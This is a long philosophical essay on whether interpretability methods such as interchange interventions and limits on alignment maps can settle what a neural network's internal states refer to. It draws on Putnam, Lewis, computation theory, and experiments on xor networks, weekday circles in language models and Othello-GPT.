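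Putnam discusses a case close to that of neural networks. Cognitive psychologists had suggested that the brain computes in an internal language, "mentalese", and uses it to represent the external world. Putnam supposes that the brain's understanding of mentalese consists entirely of its program for using it. A program refers only to what is inside the computer, so he asks how the symbols could come to apply to anything outside. The relabeling proof has a narrower scope. It applies to a network's internal variables and covers only interchange interventions, not everything that might connect a system to the world.

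### Can a causal link stop the permutation?

The natural reply to Putnam is that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". People see and hear cats, and learn the word in their presence. On a causal theory of reference, a word refers to whatever the right causal chain connects it to.

Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". The theory consists of more sentences, such as "cats cause our uses of 'cat'", and the permutation can reinterpret these too. "Causes" then stands for a new relation that links a cherry to an utterance whenever the corresponding cat really caused that utterance. The sentence about cats is still true, even though "cats" now refers to cherries. The theory would help only if "causes" already referred to one definite relation, and Putnam thinks this would take "metaphysical glue".

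In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) accepts that adding sentences to a theory doesn't fix what its words refer to, but denies that a causal constraint is a set of sentences. An interpretation that assigns cherries to "cat" can make the description of the constraint true by also reinterpreting "causes", but it still violates the constraint itself, because cherries do not cause our uses of "cat". Similarly, a twelve-year-old can't meet a minimum age of eighteen by redefining "eighteen". Button and Walsh likewise argue that if causation does fix reference, someone who reinterprets the word "causation" has misinterpreted it.

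Lewis also explains why Putnam's answer is hard to beat in a debate. The challenger can always ask how the words of the latest reply get their reference, and any explanation uses more words, so the defender never wins, even if her first reply was correct. Lewis traces the appeal of Putnam's view to the assumption that speakers make a theory of reference true by deciding to adopt it. If they did, every constraint would be one more thing that people say or think. Lewis rejects the assumption because what we say and think does not settle how our words get their reference.

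Philosophers still disagree about whether this answers Putnam's argument. Reynolds defends a later version of the argument in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*. This version is directed at indirect realism about perception, the view that we are aware of external objects only through inner intermediaries. He thinks Putnam's responses to the causal theory make better sense if indirect realism is their target, and that a causal theorist should adopt direct realism.

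Lewis is right that stating a constraint differs from satisfying it, but this doesn't tell us which constraint holds. Some causal constraints also don't pick out the intended referent. Putnam mentions the proposal that a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs in which it occurs. For most people, the dominant source of beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks. A causal theory has to explain why "electron" refers to electrons and not to an earlier or later link in the causal chain.

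### Natural properties

Lewis preferred to constrain the referents. On his view, most classes are arbitrary collections, but a few respect objective similarities in nature, and he calls these eligible referents. Eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of green things, and both are far more eligible than a random assortment. The correct interpretation best balances the eligibility of the referents with the truth of what we say. Van Fraassen (1997), in his own *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this position "anti-nominalism" because it holds both that classes are real and that they divide into natural and arbitrary ones.

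This would rule out many odd interpretations of the equality circuit. Suppose the faces come from photographs, and both photographs in a pair are always taken in the same setting, either indoors or outdoors. We could then let A3 = 1 mean "smiling indoors or frowning outdoors", and read A4 the same way. B2 would still be 1 exactly when the expressions match, and no interchange intervention would contradict this reading. Lewis can reject it because "smiling" is a more natural property than the combination.

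Lewis has no comparable reason to prefer faces to arrows. An arrow's direction is at least as natural a property as a person's expression, and "smiling" is no more natural than "frowning". He acknowledges the limit when he writes that Quine's alternatives to rabbits, such as momentary stages of rabbits or parts still attached to them, seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Naturalness counts against interpretations contrived to fit the structure, but it cannot decide between isomorphic targets that are equally natural.

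### The AND gate that is also an OR gate

Philosophers of computation have studied a version of the problem that involves no reference to outside objects. In one example, a device has two inputs and one output, each at either a low or a high voltage. The output is high only if both inputs are high. Engineers usually let high stand for 1, but the wiring doesn't require this.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
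|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

On the first labeling the device is an AND gate, because its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. On the second it is an OR gate, because its output is 1 if at least one input is 1. To exchange the labels we replace every value x by 1 − x, so the rules are related by

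OR(x, y) = 1 − AND(1 − x, 1 − y).

This exchange is a relabeling in the sense of the earlier proof, applied to all three variables together. Testing the AND hypothesis with high as 1 gives the same score as testing the OR hypothesis with high as 0. The exchange is not an automorphism of the AND rule, because it turns AND into OR. It also turns a gate that outputs 1 when its inputs are equal into one that outputs 1 when they differ.

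Mark Sprevak used the example in 2010 to argue that what a device computes depends partly on what its states represent. Oron Shagrir had given a related example in 2001, a device that distinguishes three voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The device is an AND gate if we call high 1 and the other two ranges 0, and an OR gate if we call low 0 and the other two ranges 1.

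The two descriptions group the voltages differently rather than just exchanging two labels, so they differ in their alignment maps. Each ignores a distinction that the other keeps, and a model with three values would keep both. Interchange interventions still can't distinguish the two-valued descriptions, because both give correct predictions whatever voltages the experimenter inserts.

Later authors draw different conclusions. Joe Dewhurst holds that a device performs a single computation, which we can identify from how it processes its physical states, and that "AND" and "OR" are two ways of interpreting it. Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf argued in 2021 that a system's physical behaviour usually does not determine which function it computes. Dewhurst's view fits the exchanged labels well, since both labellings describe the same wiring. But we need to know what the voltages stand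 for to tell whether an alarm goes off when both doors are open or when at least one is closed.

This matters for any account that derives an internal state's meaning from its role in a computation, as Geiger, Harding and Icard do for B2. If we need the meaning of the inputs to decide whether a component checks for sameness or difference, the component's role can't be the original source of meaning. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this circularity by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have meaning.

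### What carries over to neural networks

Newman's objection would apply to a network if a researcher claimed only that some relation among its hidden states has the structure of the equality circuit. Given enough distinct hidden states, she could sort them into groups and list pairs of groups until the list matched the circuit. She could do this even for a network with random weights, so she would learn nothing from the match about how the network works.

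Interchange interventions support a much stronger claim. The experimenter says in advance which states carry B1 and B2, and the relation between them and the output is causal, which makes it a definite relation in Newman's sense. The claim can also be false, as shown by the low scores for the misaligned B1 and for the rival hypothesis about copying the first object.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations with a given structure exist, which tells us how many objects there are. On the second, we know how the relations between the objects are structured, but not which objects they are. Lutz considers this second kind of knowledge far from trivial. The evidence about a network's vehicles fits the second reading and gives us even more, because we can also identify the activations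 that stand in the relations.

This advantage depends on limits to the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm fits any network when the map is unrestricted, a result that resembles Newman's theorem. A researcher who can translate activations into values however she likes has much the same freedom as someone who can choose any list of pairs as a relation.

No comparable result exists for the relation between the network and the world. Many domains match the circuit, including faces, arrows, and coins that show heads or tails. We can make each match informative by naming the relation, such as "has the same expression", but then we have several informative matches. We still lack a definite relation that holds between the activations and the faces but not between the activations and the arrows. Patching can't supply it, because it changes nothing outside the network.

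Putnam's more radical doubt, about whether any words refer determinately, does not carry over to B2. A researcher who asks whether B2 is about faces or arrows already has words for both. Lewis gives an ordinary example of this situation, in which a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The detective can do this because "murder" and his other words already refer. If Putnam's argument showed that no words refer determinately, the reference of the researcher's word "face" would be as indeterminate as that of the network's activations, and networks would pose no special problem. So we can accept Lewis's reply to Putnam in full and still not know what B2 is about.

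Lewis's distinction between stating a constraint and satisfying it is more useful here. Suppose the researcher adds a variable called "expression" to her causal model and draws an arrow from it to A3. If she only intervenes inside the network, she has only added more theory, and a rival can rename the variable "direction" and keep every result. But if a camera connects the network to people's faces, renaming the variable doesn't change that physical connection, so the connection could serve as the kind of constraint Lewis had in mind. It would still have to pick out the faces as the target, rather than the image on the sensor or the light in between.

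## Can limits on the alignment fix what a variable is about?

More than one explanation can have perfect interchange intervention accuracy, so researchers have proposed several ways to narrow the choice. None of them settles whether a variable is about faces or arrows, because they limit the alignment map or the causal model, and the target depends on the interpretation map ρ.

An explanation of the equality network can fail to be unique in its location, algorithm or target. The location is the set of units or directions that carries a variable such as B1. The algorithm is the causal model, such as the circuit with B1 and B2 or the rival circuit with D1 and D2. The target is what B2 is about. In the hand-built network, we know the location and the algorithm because a person put them there, but the target is still undetermined.

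### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute xor, which is 1 if its two inputs differ. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, so a computer can search all its possible explanations.

They searched in two ways. First, they deleted units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 subnetworks that still computed xor without error. They then listed the ways to read every remaining unit in each subnetwork as a logic gate, and found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per subnetwork. Second, they started from two algorithms for xor and looked for groups of units that carried the intermediate variables with 100% accuracy. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm, so neither the location nor the algorithm was unique.

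A subnetwork from another network of the same size has 24 readings. In twelve of them, one hidden unit computes "not both inputs are 1", and in the other twelve the same unit computes "neither input is 1". The two groups differ in the cutoff between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1, much as the two descriptions of Shagrir's three-voltage device do.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to about 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to four gates. These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same enumeration on a language model.

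By convention, the counts exclude relabelings. The larger activations of a hidden unit always get the value 1, so swapping 0 and 1 does not count as a new reading. Without this convention, the subnetwork above would have 384 readings instead of 24, because each of its four hidden units could use either code. The convention is sensible because swapping the values changes only the notation.

The counts also don't include the choice of target. Xor describes a hallway lamp that is on when its two switches are in different positions, and it also describes whether two coins landed on different sides. Each of the 45,702 explanations from the two searches fits both targets, so narrowing the list to one explanation would not determine whether it is about the lamp or the coins.

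Sun and Toneva avoid such lists by asking only whether two networks share an algorithm. They change parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which gives further networks with the same algorithm. They then check whether the two original networks' internal representations differ more from each other than from those of their own altered versions. They applied this method to the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models, on a task where earlier work had found that the families use different circuits. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

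This helps identify a network's algorithm. To see whether it also identifies the target, suppose we make two copies of the equality network and connect one to a camera that codes faces and the other to a camera that codes arrows. If both cameras send the same zeros and ones, the copies have identical representations and the method will classify them as equivalent. That is correct for their algorithm but leaves open whether they represent the same thing.

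### What an unrestricted map can do

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues, that an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network, rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different states.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
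- The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, as the algorithm does.

The hand-built equality network violates the second assumption. Its first hidden layer has the same state for the inputs (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1), so no map could recover A1 from that layer. Trained networks usually keep more information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind current language models, almost surely satisfy this assumption before training, if we ignore rounding.

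To illustrate the proof, suppose a layer takes only three states, one for each of three inputs, and the map gives these states the new coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so the experimenter can assign any variable of the algorithm to the first coordinate and look up the variable's value for that input in a list.

She then copies the first coordinate from the second input into a run on the first input, which gives (2, 1). No input produces this pair. To continue the run, she has to translate the pair back into a state of the network. With an unrestricted map she may choose almost any unused state, so she chooses one that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. Doing this for every such pair gives her a perfect score, but the agreement comes from her choices and is no evidence of how the network computes its answers.

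The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps from data, using reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. They tested the equality task and a task with names, in which a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found something and that Kristi gave it to someone. The correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm for the names task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

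| Network | Hypothesis | Accuracy with a reversible network as the map |
|---|---|---|
| Equality network, trained | two separate equality checks | near perfect in all three layers |
| Equality network, untrained | two separate equality checks | over 80% in the best of five runs (first layer) |
| Equality network, trained | copy of the first object | about 50% |
| Pythia language models, untrained | order of the names | 100% |

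The untrained networks have random weights and can't solve either task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Their high scores are therefore more worrying than the theorem. A learned map can supply a computation that the network doesn't perform, even when the experimenter measures accuracy on input pairs held out from the map's training.

Reversible networks learned the required maps for the two equality checks and for the order of the names, but not for the hypothesis about copying the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the network was too small in that case, because further experiments suggested that the hidden states do contain the first object's identity. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions "strikingly difficult" to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This description fits the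 first-object case but not the others. We can't rely on such maps being hard to learn, so the experimenter has to limit them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are nevertheless willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, because a perfect alignment always lets the experimenter control the network in the algorithm's terms, however strange the map. They add that many of these claims of implementation are true but explain little. Someone who only wants to change the network's answers can accept their view and ignore the target. But someone who reads B2 to find out whether two people have the same expression needs to know that B2 is about their faces.

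### Linear maps

The most common limit is to allow only linear maps, usually rotations. A rotation preserves the distances between states, so it can't send each unwanted combination wherever a prediction requires. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Sutter and colleagues found that a large reversible network scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, while linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained. The linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's own performance on the task.

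This suggests that linear maps detect something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may contribute part of the solution.

One argument for allowing only linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read information in linear form. But a researcher who tests only linear maps can miss a variable stored in another form. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, though when they wrote, they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model.

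Suppose a rotation locates B2 in a trained equality network with 100% accuracy, and we then change the target from faces to arrows. The rotation, the directions that carry B2, and the cutoff between B2's two values all stay the same. The alignment map τ is still linear, and it still meets any other limit it met before, because replacing faces with arrows changes only ρ.

A researcher could instead apply the limit to the whole path from activation to world, and require the quantity in the world to be a linear function of the activation. If an activation rises in proportion to the side of a square, it can't also rise in proportion to the area, so this stricter rule excludes the area. It still allows the perimeter, which is always four times the side, and the sides of squares on a second screen that are always twice as large. In effect, the rule adds proportion to the relations that an isomorphism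 has to preserve, and every target that preserves proportion as well remains.

### Simplicity

A preference for simple explanations also counts against the maps in the proof, which need a separate entry for every combination of states. For the name task, aligning the 410-million-parameter Pythia model required a reversible network with eight layers early in the model's training, but only one or two layers later. So the complexity of the required map gives some information about the network.

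Turning this preference into a rule is harder. Researchers who trained probes had the same problem, since a powerful probe can memorise an answer that the network doesn't use. They proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues note that the debate was never settled. Choosing the simplest algorithm doesn't always work either. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

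Geiger, Harding and Icard give a better reason to prefer simple algorithms. People and neural networks both tend to favour short descriptions when they learn, so a compact algorithm may be closer to what a network has learned and may predict its behaviour better. But this reason can't settle whether the equality circuit's inputs stand for faces or for arrows, because the circuit has three rules and an equally complex alignment map in both cases.

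We could also penalize complex interpretation maps. This would count against the interpretation in which the two positions of a pair use opposite codes, because it needs two lists of codes instead of one. It would also count against reading A3 = 1 as "smiling indoors or frowning outdoors", at least in a language that has no single word for that combination. This resembles Lewis's preference for natural properties, and like that preference, it can't decide between "smiling is 1 and frowning is 0" and "up is 1 and down is 0", because they are equally simple.

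### Generalisation to new inputs

An alignment map generalises if it still gives correct predictions on inputs that the experimenter did not use to find it. Requiring maps to generalise works as a limit only if the new inputs differ enough from the original ones. The maps for the untrained networks met this requirement on new pairs of inputs from the same source. But when Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low because the map depended on the particular names used to fit it.

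Passing a test of this kind would still not fix the target. Suppose the name task is a record of gifts, and the map works for every new name. We can reinterpret each gift as a repayment between two other people, where each person in the original record is matched with exactly one person in the new one. A new name refers to a new person under both interpretations, and the map's predictions are correct on the same runs.

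The network itself can also generalise, and this bears more on what a variable is about. Geiger, Harding and Icard point to a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which locating causal variables with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on changed versions of a task. In one example, the model is asked whether a price lies between two numbers, in Canadian dollars or in Turkish lira. If it uses the same variables for both currencies, we have some reason to expect it to handle a third.

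We can try this on the hand-built equality network. Let 0 and 1 stand for frowning and smiling as before, and let 2 and 3 stand for arrows pointing down and up. On the input (1, 1, 2, 3), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, and the network gives y = 0.01, which correctly means "no". If we replace the first two hidden units with their state on the source (0, 1, 2, 2), using the same weights and alignment map as before, y becomes 0, as the circuit predicts.

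Before this test, a researcher could have said that B2 represents "same expression". That description is now too narrow, because B2 is also 1 when two arrows point the same way, and arrows have no expression. The evidence now best supports "same", which covers both cases with one rule and predicts what happens with further symbols. But the test's success gives no reason to choose either faces or arrows alone as the target.

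Success on a few new symbols doesn't establish sameness for all symbols either. If one pair differs by 1 and the other by 200, the hand-built network's output formula gives 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01. The network outputs "no", but the correct output is "yes" because both pairs differ.

Within the range where the network works, the new symbols allow more relabelings. With four symbols that can all appear together, there are 24 ways to assign the two expressions and the two directions to them, and each preserves which symbols are the same and which are different. We can also replace the expressions and directions with something else, such as a coin's two sides and a switch's two positions. Every correct prediction about faces and arrows then becomes a correct prediction about coins and switches.

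A failure on arrows would be more informative. When the child judges faces correctly but arrows incorrectly, her failure distinguishes the two, but only because the experimenter shows her real arrows and her eyes produce the input. A network that receives the codes 0 and 1 directly can't fail this way, because the numbers are the same whichever objects they stand for. The evidence in the child's case comes from how her inputs depend on the world, and limiting the alignment map doesn't provide that evidence.

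Geiger, Harding and Icard mention another possible limit, accepting only alignments that agree with an independent account of what the states represent. Such an account could exclude many algorithms and settle whether to describe the two-voltage gate as AND or OR. It could also exclude the arrows, provided that it already includes the claim that the inputs are about faces.

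## How much do interpreted inputs and outputs settle?

If we assume, as Geiger and colleagues do, that the inputs and outputs of the equality circuit already have known meanings, we can work out what its internal variables are about. This is because the rules of a causal model connect each internal variable to the inputs, either directly or through other variables.

Once A3 and A4 stand for faces and use the same code, B2 has to be about matching expressions. This rules out the arrow interpretation and the interpretation with opposite codes.

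If we assume only that C = 1 means "the two pairs show the same relation", then faces, arrows and opposite codes all remain possible, because they all give C the same meaning. If we also learn that A3 = 1 means a smiling face, A4 could still use the opposite code.

An anchor is an item whose interpretation we know independently of the structure, such as an output of known meaning. It excludes every relabeling that would change its interpretation. If we know the domain, the remaining relabelings are the automorphisms of the domain that leave every anchor unchanged, and for some structures we can count them.

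### Counting the relabelings of a week

Number the weekdays from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. Weekday arithmetic then follows the rule

answer = day + offset (modulo 7),

where "modulo 7" means that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7. Three days after Friday is 4 + 3 = 7, which leaves the remainder 0, so the answer is Monday.

A relabeling consists of a permutation f of the days, which we use for both starting days and answers, and a permutation g of the offsets. It preserves the arithmetic if f(d + k) = f(d) + g(k) for every day d and offset k. There are 5,040 permutations of seven items, so there are more than 25 million pairs of f and g. The following pairs preserve the arithmetic:

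f(d) = u·d + v and g(k) = u·k, with u from 1 to 6 and v from 0 to 6.

With the days numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, replacing each day d with u·d + v and each offset k with u·k preserves addition modulo 7, because (u·d + v) + u·k equals u·(d + k) + v. There are six choices for u, which must be nonzero, and seven for v, giving 42 relabelings, including the one that changes nothing. For example, u = 3 and v = 2 turn Friday into Monday, Monday into Wednesday, and an offset of three into an offset of two. "Three days after Friday is Monday" becomes "two days after Monday is Wednesday", which is also true.

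No other pair works. Setting d = 0 in the condition gives f(k) = f(0) + g(k), so f is g plus a constant, which we call v. Substituting this back gives g(d + k) = g(d) + g(k). An offset of k is k steps of 1, so g(k) is k times g(1), which is the number u. The number u can't be 0, because then every offset would become 0.

Anchors reduce the 42 labelings. If we know what the offsets mean, u must be 1, which leaves the seven rotations of the week. If we also know which day one label stands for, v must be 0 and only the original labeling is left. For months, the same calculation uses 12 instead of 7, and u can only be 1, 5, 7 or 11, because multiplying by any other number sends two different offsets to the same one.

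| What we know | Weekday relabelings left | Month relabelings left |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 42 | 48 |
| the offset "one" | 7 | 12 |
| the offset "six" | 7 | 48 |
| one day or month | 6 | 4 |
| Monday and Tuesday, or January and February | 1 | 1 |
| Monday and Sunday, or January and July | 1 | 4 |
| one day or month, and the offset "one" | 1 | 1 |

Which anchors we have can matter more than how many. Any two weekdays are enough to fix the labels of the rest, but January and July still leave four relabelings of the months. If we number January 0 and July 6, multiplying every month's number by 1, 5, 7 or 11 modulo 12 leaves both unchanged, and multiplying by 11 reverses the order of the other months.

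The table also assumes that we know the domain. Seven seats in a circle have the same structure as the days of the week, so there are another 42 ways to read the arithmetic as being about seats. Knowing that one value stands for Monday rules these out, but it doesn't rule out a contrived domain of Monday and six seats, with a relation invented to match. To rule that out, we also have to know that an offset counts days.

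### Circles of days in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for the states that language models use to do this arithmetic in ordinary English. They gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and seven offsets give 49 prompts, and twelve months with twelve offsets give 144.

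| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

All three models contain states that lie on a circle in calendar order, with one point for each weekday or month. Yet GPT-2 scores only about as well as random guessing among the days or months, so a circle that matches the week is no evidence that a model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in the other two models to test whether they affect the models' answers.

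They took the model's state at the word for the starting day and kept the five directions in which it varies most across prompts. They then fitted a linear map from these directions to a circle, with the seven days evenly spaced in calendar order. To change Monday into Thursday, they moved the state to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average over all prompts. This differs slightly from an interchange intervention because the new value comes from the label "Thursday" rather than from a second run.

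They made six such changes to each weekday prompt and eleven to each month prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved from the original answer to the new one. In early layers, changing only the position on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer. In one layer of Mistral, they also placed the state at many other points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended on the angle. So the circle carries the starting day, and later processing uses it.

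The fitted circle also narrows down the relabelings, though not to one. If we shift every day's number by v before fitting, the points on the target circle rotate, the fitted map rotates with them, and the intervention writes exactly the same numbers into the model. Reversing the order of the week also changes nothing, because it only reflects the circle. But u = 2 would place Monday next to Friday, and a linear map can't rearrange seven points on a plain circle in this way. Of the 42 relabelings, the 14 that keep neighbouring days next to each other fit equally well. The other 28 drop out only if nearness on the circle must correspond to nearness in time, which adds one more relation for the isomorphism to preserve.

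Engels and colleagues scored the models' answers as words, so they didn't have to choose among the 14. For example, when the correct answer was Saturday, an intervention succeeded if it raised the score of "Saturday". Because the question and the answer were both in English, every day and every offset was an anchor.

### A state that gives both "February" and "14"

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by moving around such a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8, and later layers turn the sum of 14 into February. The model does have a circle for the starting month, as in the earlier experiments. It has already combined the month and the offset at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears reliably only from about layer 22.

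Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry the answer in four tasks about months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They then patched states from one task into another. Patching the state from "6+8=" into a months prompt, for example, should make the model answer February. Across the three calendar and clock tasks, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months about as often as in normal runs. When they patched states from months prompts into sums, the model printed the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never printed a month.

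One state therefore leads to "February" in one prompt and "14" in another, although we know how to read both outputs. The state can't simply stand for a month of the year, because sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September but give different numbers when patched into an addition prompt. We could still say it stands for the fourteenth month counted from January, since this fits every months prompt. Feucht and colleagues say it stands for the number 14. Their reading is better because it covers all four tasks with one description, and the same 28 neurons do most of the adding in layer 18 in each task.

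The numerals also provide a fixed reference that the weekdays lack. Everyone agrees that August is month 8, but people disagree about whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday, so Feucht and colleagues had to use further experiments to choose their weekday numbers. When they patch a weekday state into a sum, the model prints a numeral, which is evidence about the number it uses for that day, and so about v in the earlier count.

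### A token fixes a word

A language model receives and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When Engels and colleagues check that a model answers "Wednesday", they identify a word, and they must also assume that "Wednesday" refers to Wednesday to identify a day.

In an imaginary country, people use each English weekday name for the following day, so they call Tuesday "Monday" and Thursday "Wednesday". The same sentences of weekday arithmetic are true there as here. For example, "Two days from Monday is Wednesday" is true there because two days from Tuesday is Thursday. A model trained only on such sentences would have the same weights in both countries, and every patch would have the same result. But its answer "Wednesday" would mean Wednesday here and Thursday there. This is the relabeling with u = 1 and v = 1, and knowing the word for every input and output does not rule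 it out.

Real training text contains much more than arithmetic, and sentences about weekends might rule out the shift. But they would do so because the week is irregular, not because anyone had interpreted the tokens.

The words also form a cycle. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a research post by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains the circle of months by the way people write. January is close to December and February in the year, so the three names tend to occur in similar contexts, and a model that learns these contexts arranges the months in a circle. On this explanation, the circle inside the model matches both the cycle of months in time and the cycle of words ordered by the similarity of their contexts. Each word names one month, so the two cycles are isomorphic, and a patch that turns "February" into "May" fits both.

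Most readers will say that the model's printed answer is about the month, which is reasonable because they read "February" as an English word. It is less obvious that a state in layer 18, which nobody reads, is also about the month. A researcher can extend the meaning of the words to the states that produce them, as Geiger and colleagues extend the meaning of A3 and A4 to B2. She then needs a separate account of how the words came to refer to months and whether they also refer to months when the model produces them.

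### What true equations leave open

Could a model work out what words refer to from enough true sentences? Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, study an idealized learner that has access only to text. It can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answer is always correct. Programmers assert such equalities when they test code, for example that x equals 3. "Two days from Monday is Wednesday" has the same form, because it equates two descriptions of a day.

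The learner succeeds if it can give each expression an internal code so that, in any given context, two codes count as equal exactly when their expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation and prove that it is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. To encode an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the expression, and uses the position of the first match as the code.

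For example, take a language with the digits 0 to 9 and a plus sign, and start the list with the empty string at position 0, so that "4" is at position 5. The learner compares "2+2" with the empty string, "0", "1", "2", "3" and "4" in turn, finds the first match at "4", and returns 5. It also returns 5 for "4" and "1+3". The learner can now identify equal sums, but 5 is only a position in the list, and nothing connects it to the number four.

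Merrill and colleagues deliberately ask only for representations that are isomorphic to the meanings with respect to equality. They grant that a system without access to the world can't understand a word if understanding means identifying the object the word refers to. The relabeling argument leads to the same limit, because a bijection preserves equality and the learner's queries test only equality. If the weekday sentences are its only evidence, the learner can't choose among the 42 relabelings.

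Their second theorem concerns languages in which an expression's value can change with the context. In their example, short programs check whether a number n is below a secret limit, which may be infinite. The learner can make any finite number of queries, each asking whether the check gives "true" for a particular n. If every answer is yes, the limit could be infinite or just above the largest n queried. So no algorithm can emulate every language in this family.

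This failure differs from the one about days, where no question about equality separates two relabelings. In this one, a finite limit and an infinite limit give different results for some larger n, so one more question could separate them. The theorem also requires a perfect result in every context, and Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages. The theorem gives us little reason to doubt that a language model can learn how the names of the days relate. The first theorem matters more here, because it describes a learner that succeeds completely and still cannot tell what the expressions refer to.

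### Othello boards without colours

Board games give a model more structure to learn than the week does. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Each token names a square, and the researchers never gave the model a board or the rules. They could still read the state of the board from its activations with a non-linear probe. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe also works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white.

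In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. If we don't know which square each token names, we can read the list of moves in several ways. Rotating the board by 180 degrees, or reflecting it in either long diagonal, turns every legal game into another legal game. Learning what the token "d3" stands for rules out all three transformations, since each moves d3 to another square. Learning what "a1" stands for rules out only two, because reflecting the board in the diagonal through a1 leaves a1 in place.

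Colour is harder to determine. The list of moves doesn't mention it, so we can exchange black and white throughout a game without changing any tokens. Even if we know which square each token stands for, the inputs and outputs don't determine whether an internal state stands for a black disc or a white one. They do distinguish "mine" from "yours", because a player has to trap the opponent's discs. A researcher who wants colours can add the rulebook's convention that black moves first, but the tokens don't contain it.

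*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, treats a game as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each token. The paper defines recovery without specifying what the states are. A language model recovers the automaton if, after every legal sequence, it can produce exactly the continuations that the automaton allows.

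By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest automaton for such a game has one state for each set of possible continuations, so boards that allow the same continuations share a state. A board and its copy with all the colours exchanged and the other player to move allow the same continuations, so the smallest automaton doesn't record colour.

Any two smallest automata for the same game differ only in the names of their states. Once the tokens and the starting state are fixed, there is only one way to match the states, because each sequence of tokens must lead to corresponding states in both automata. So anyone who can interpret the tokens can say exactly which moves lead to each state and which may follow it.

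### Maps of Manhattan

Real models often fall short of this ideal, and common tests can miss the failure. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

They therefore test longer continuations. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different states, and the model should identify continuations that are legal after one but not the other. They also replace some of the model's moves with other legal ones, called detours, and check whether it still finishes correctly. They apply these tests to two versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers trained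 on directions through Manhattan. Each score in the table runs from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Compression (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Valid results with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, artificial games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
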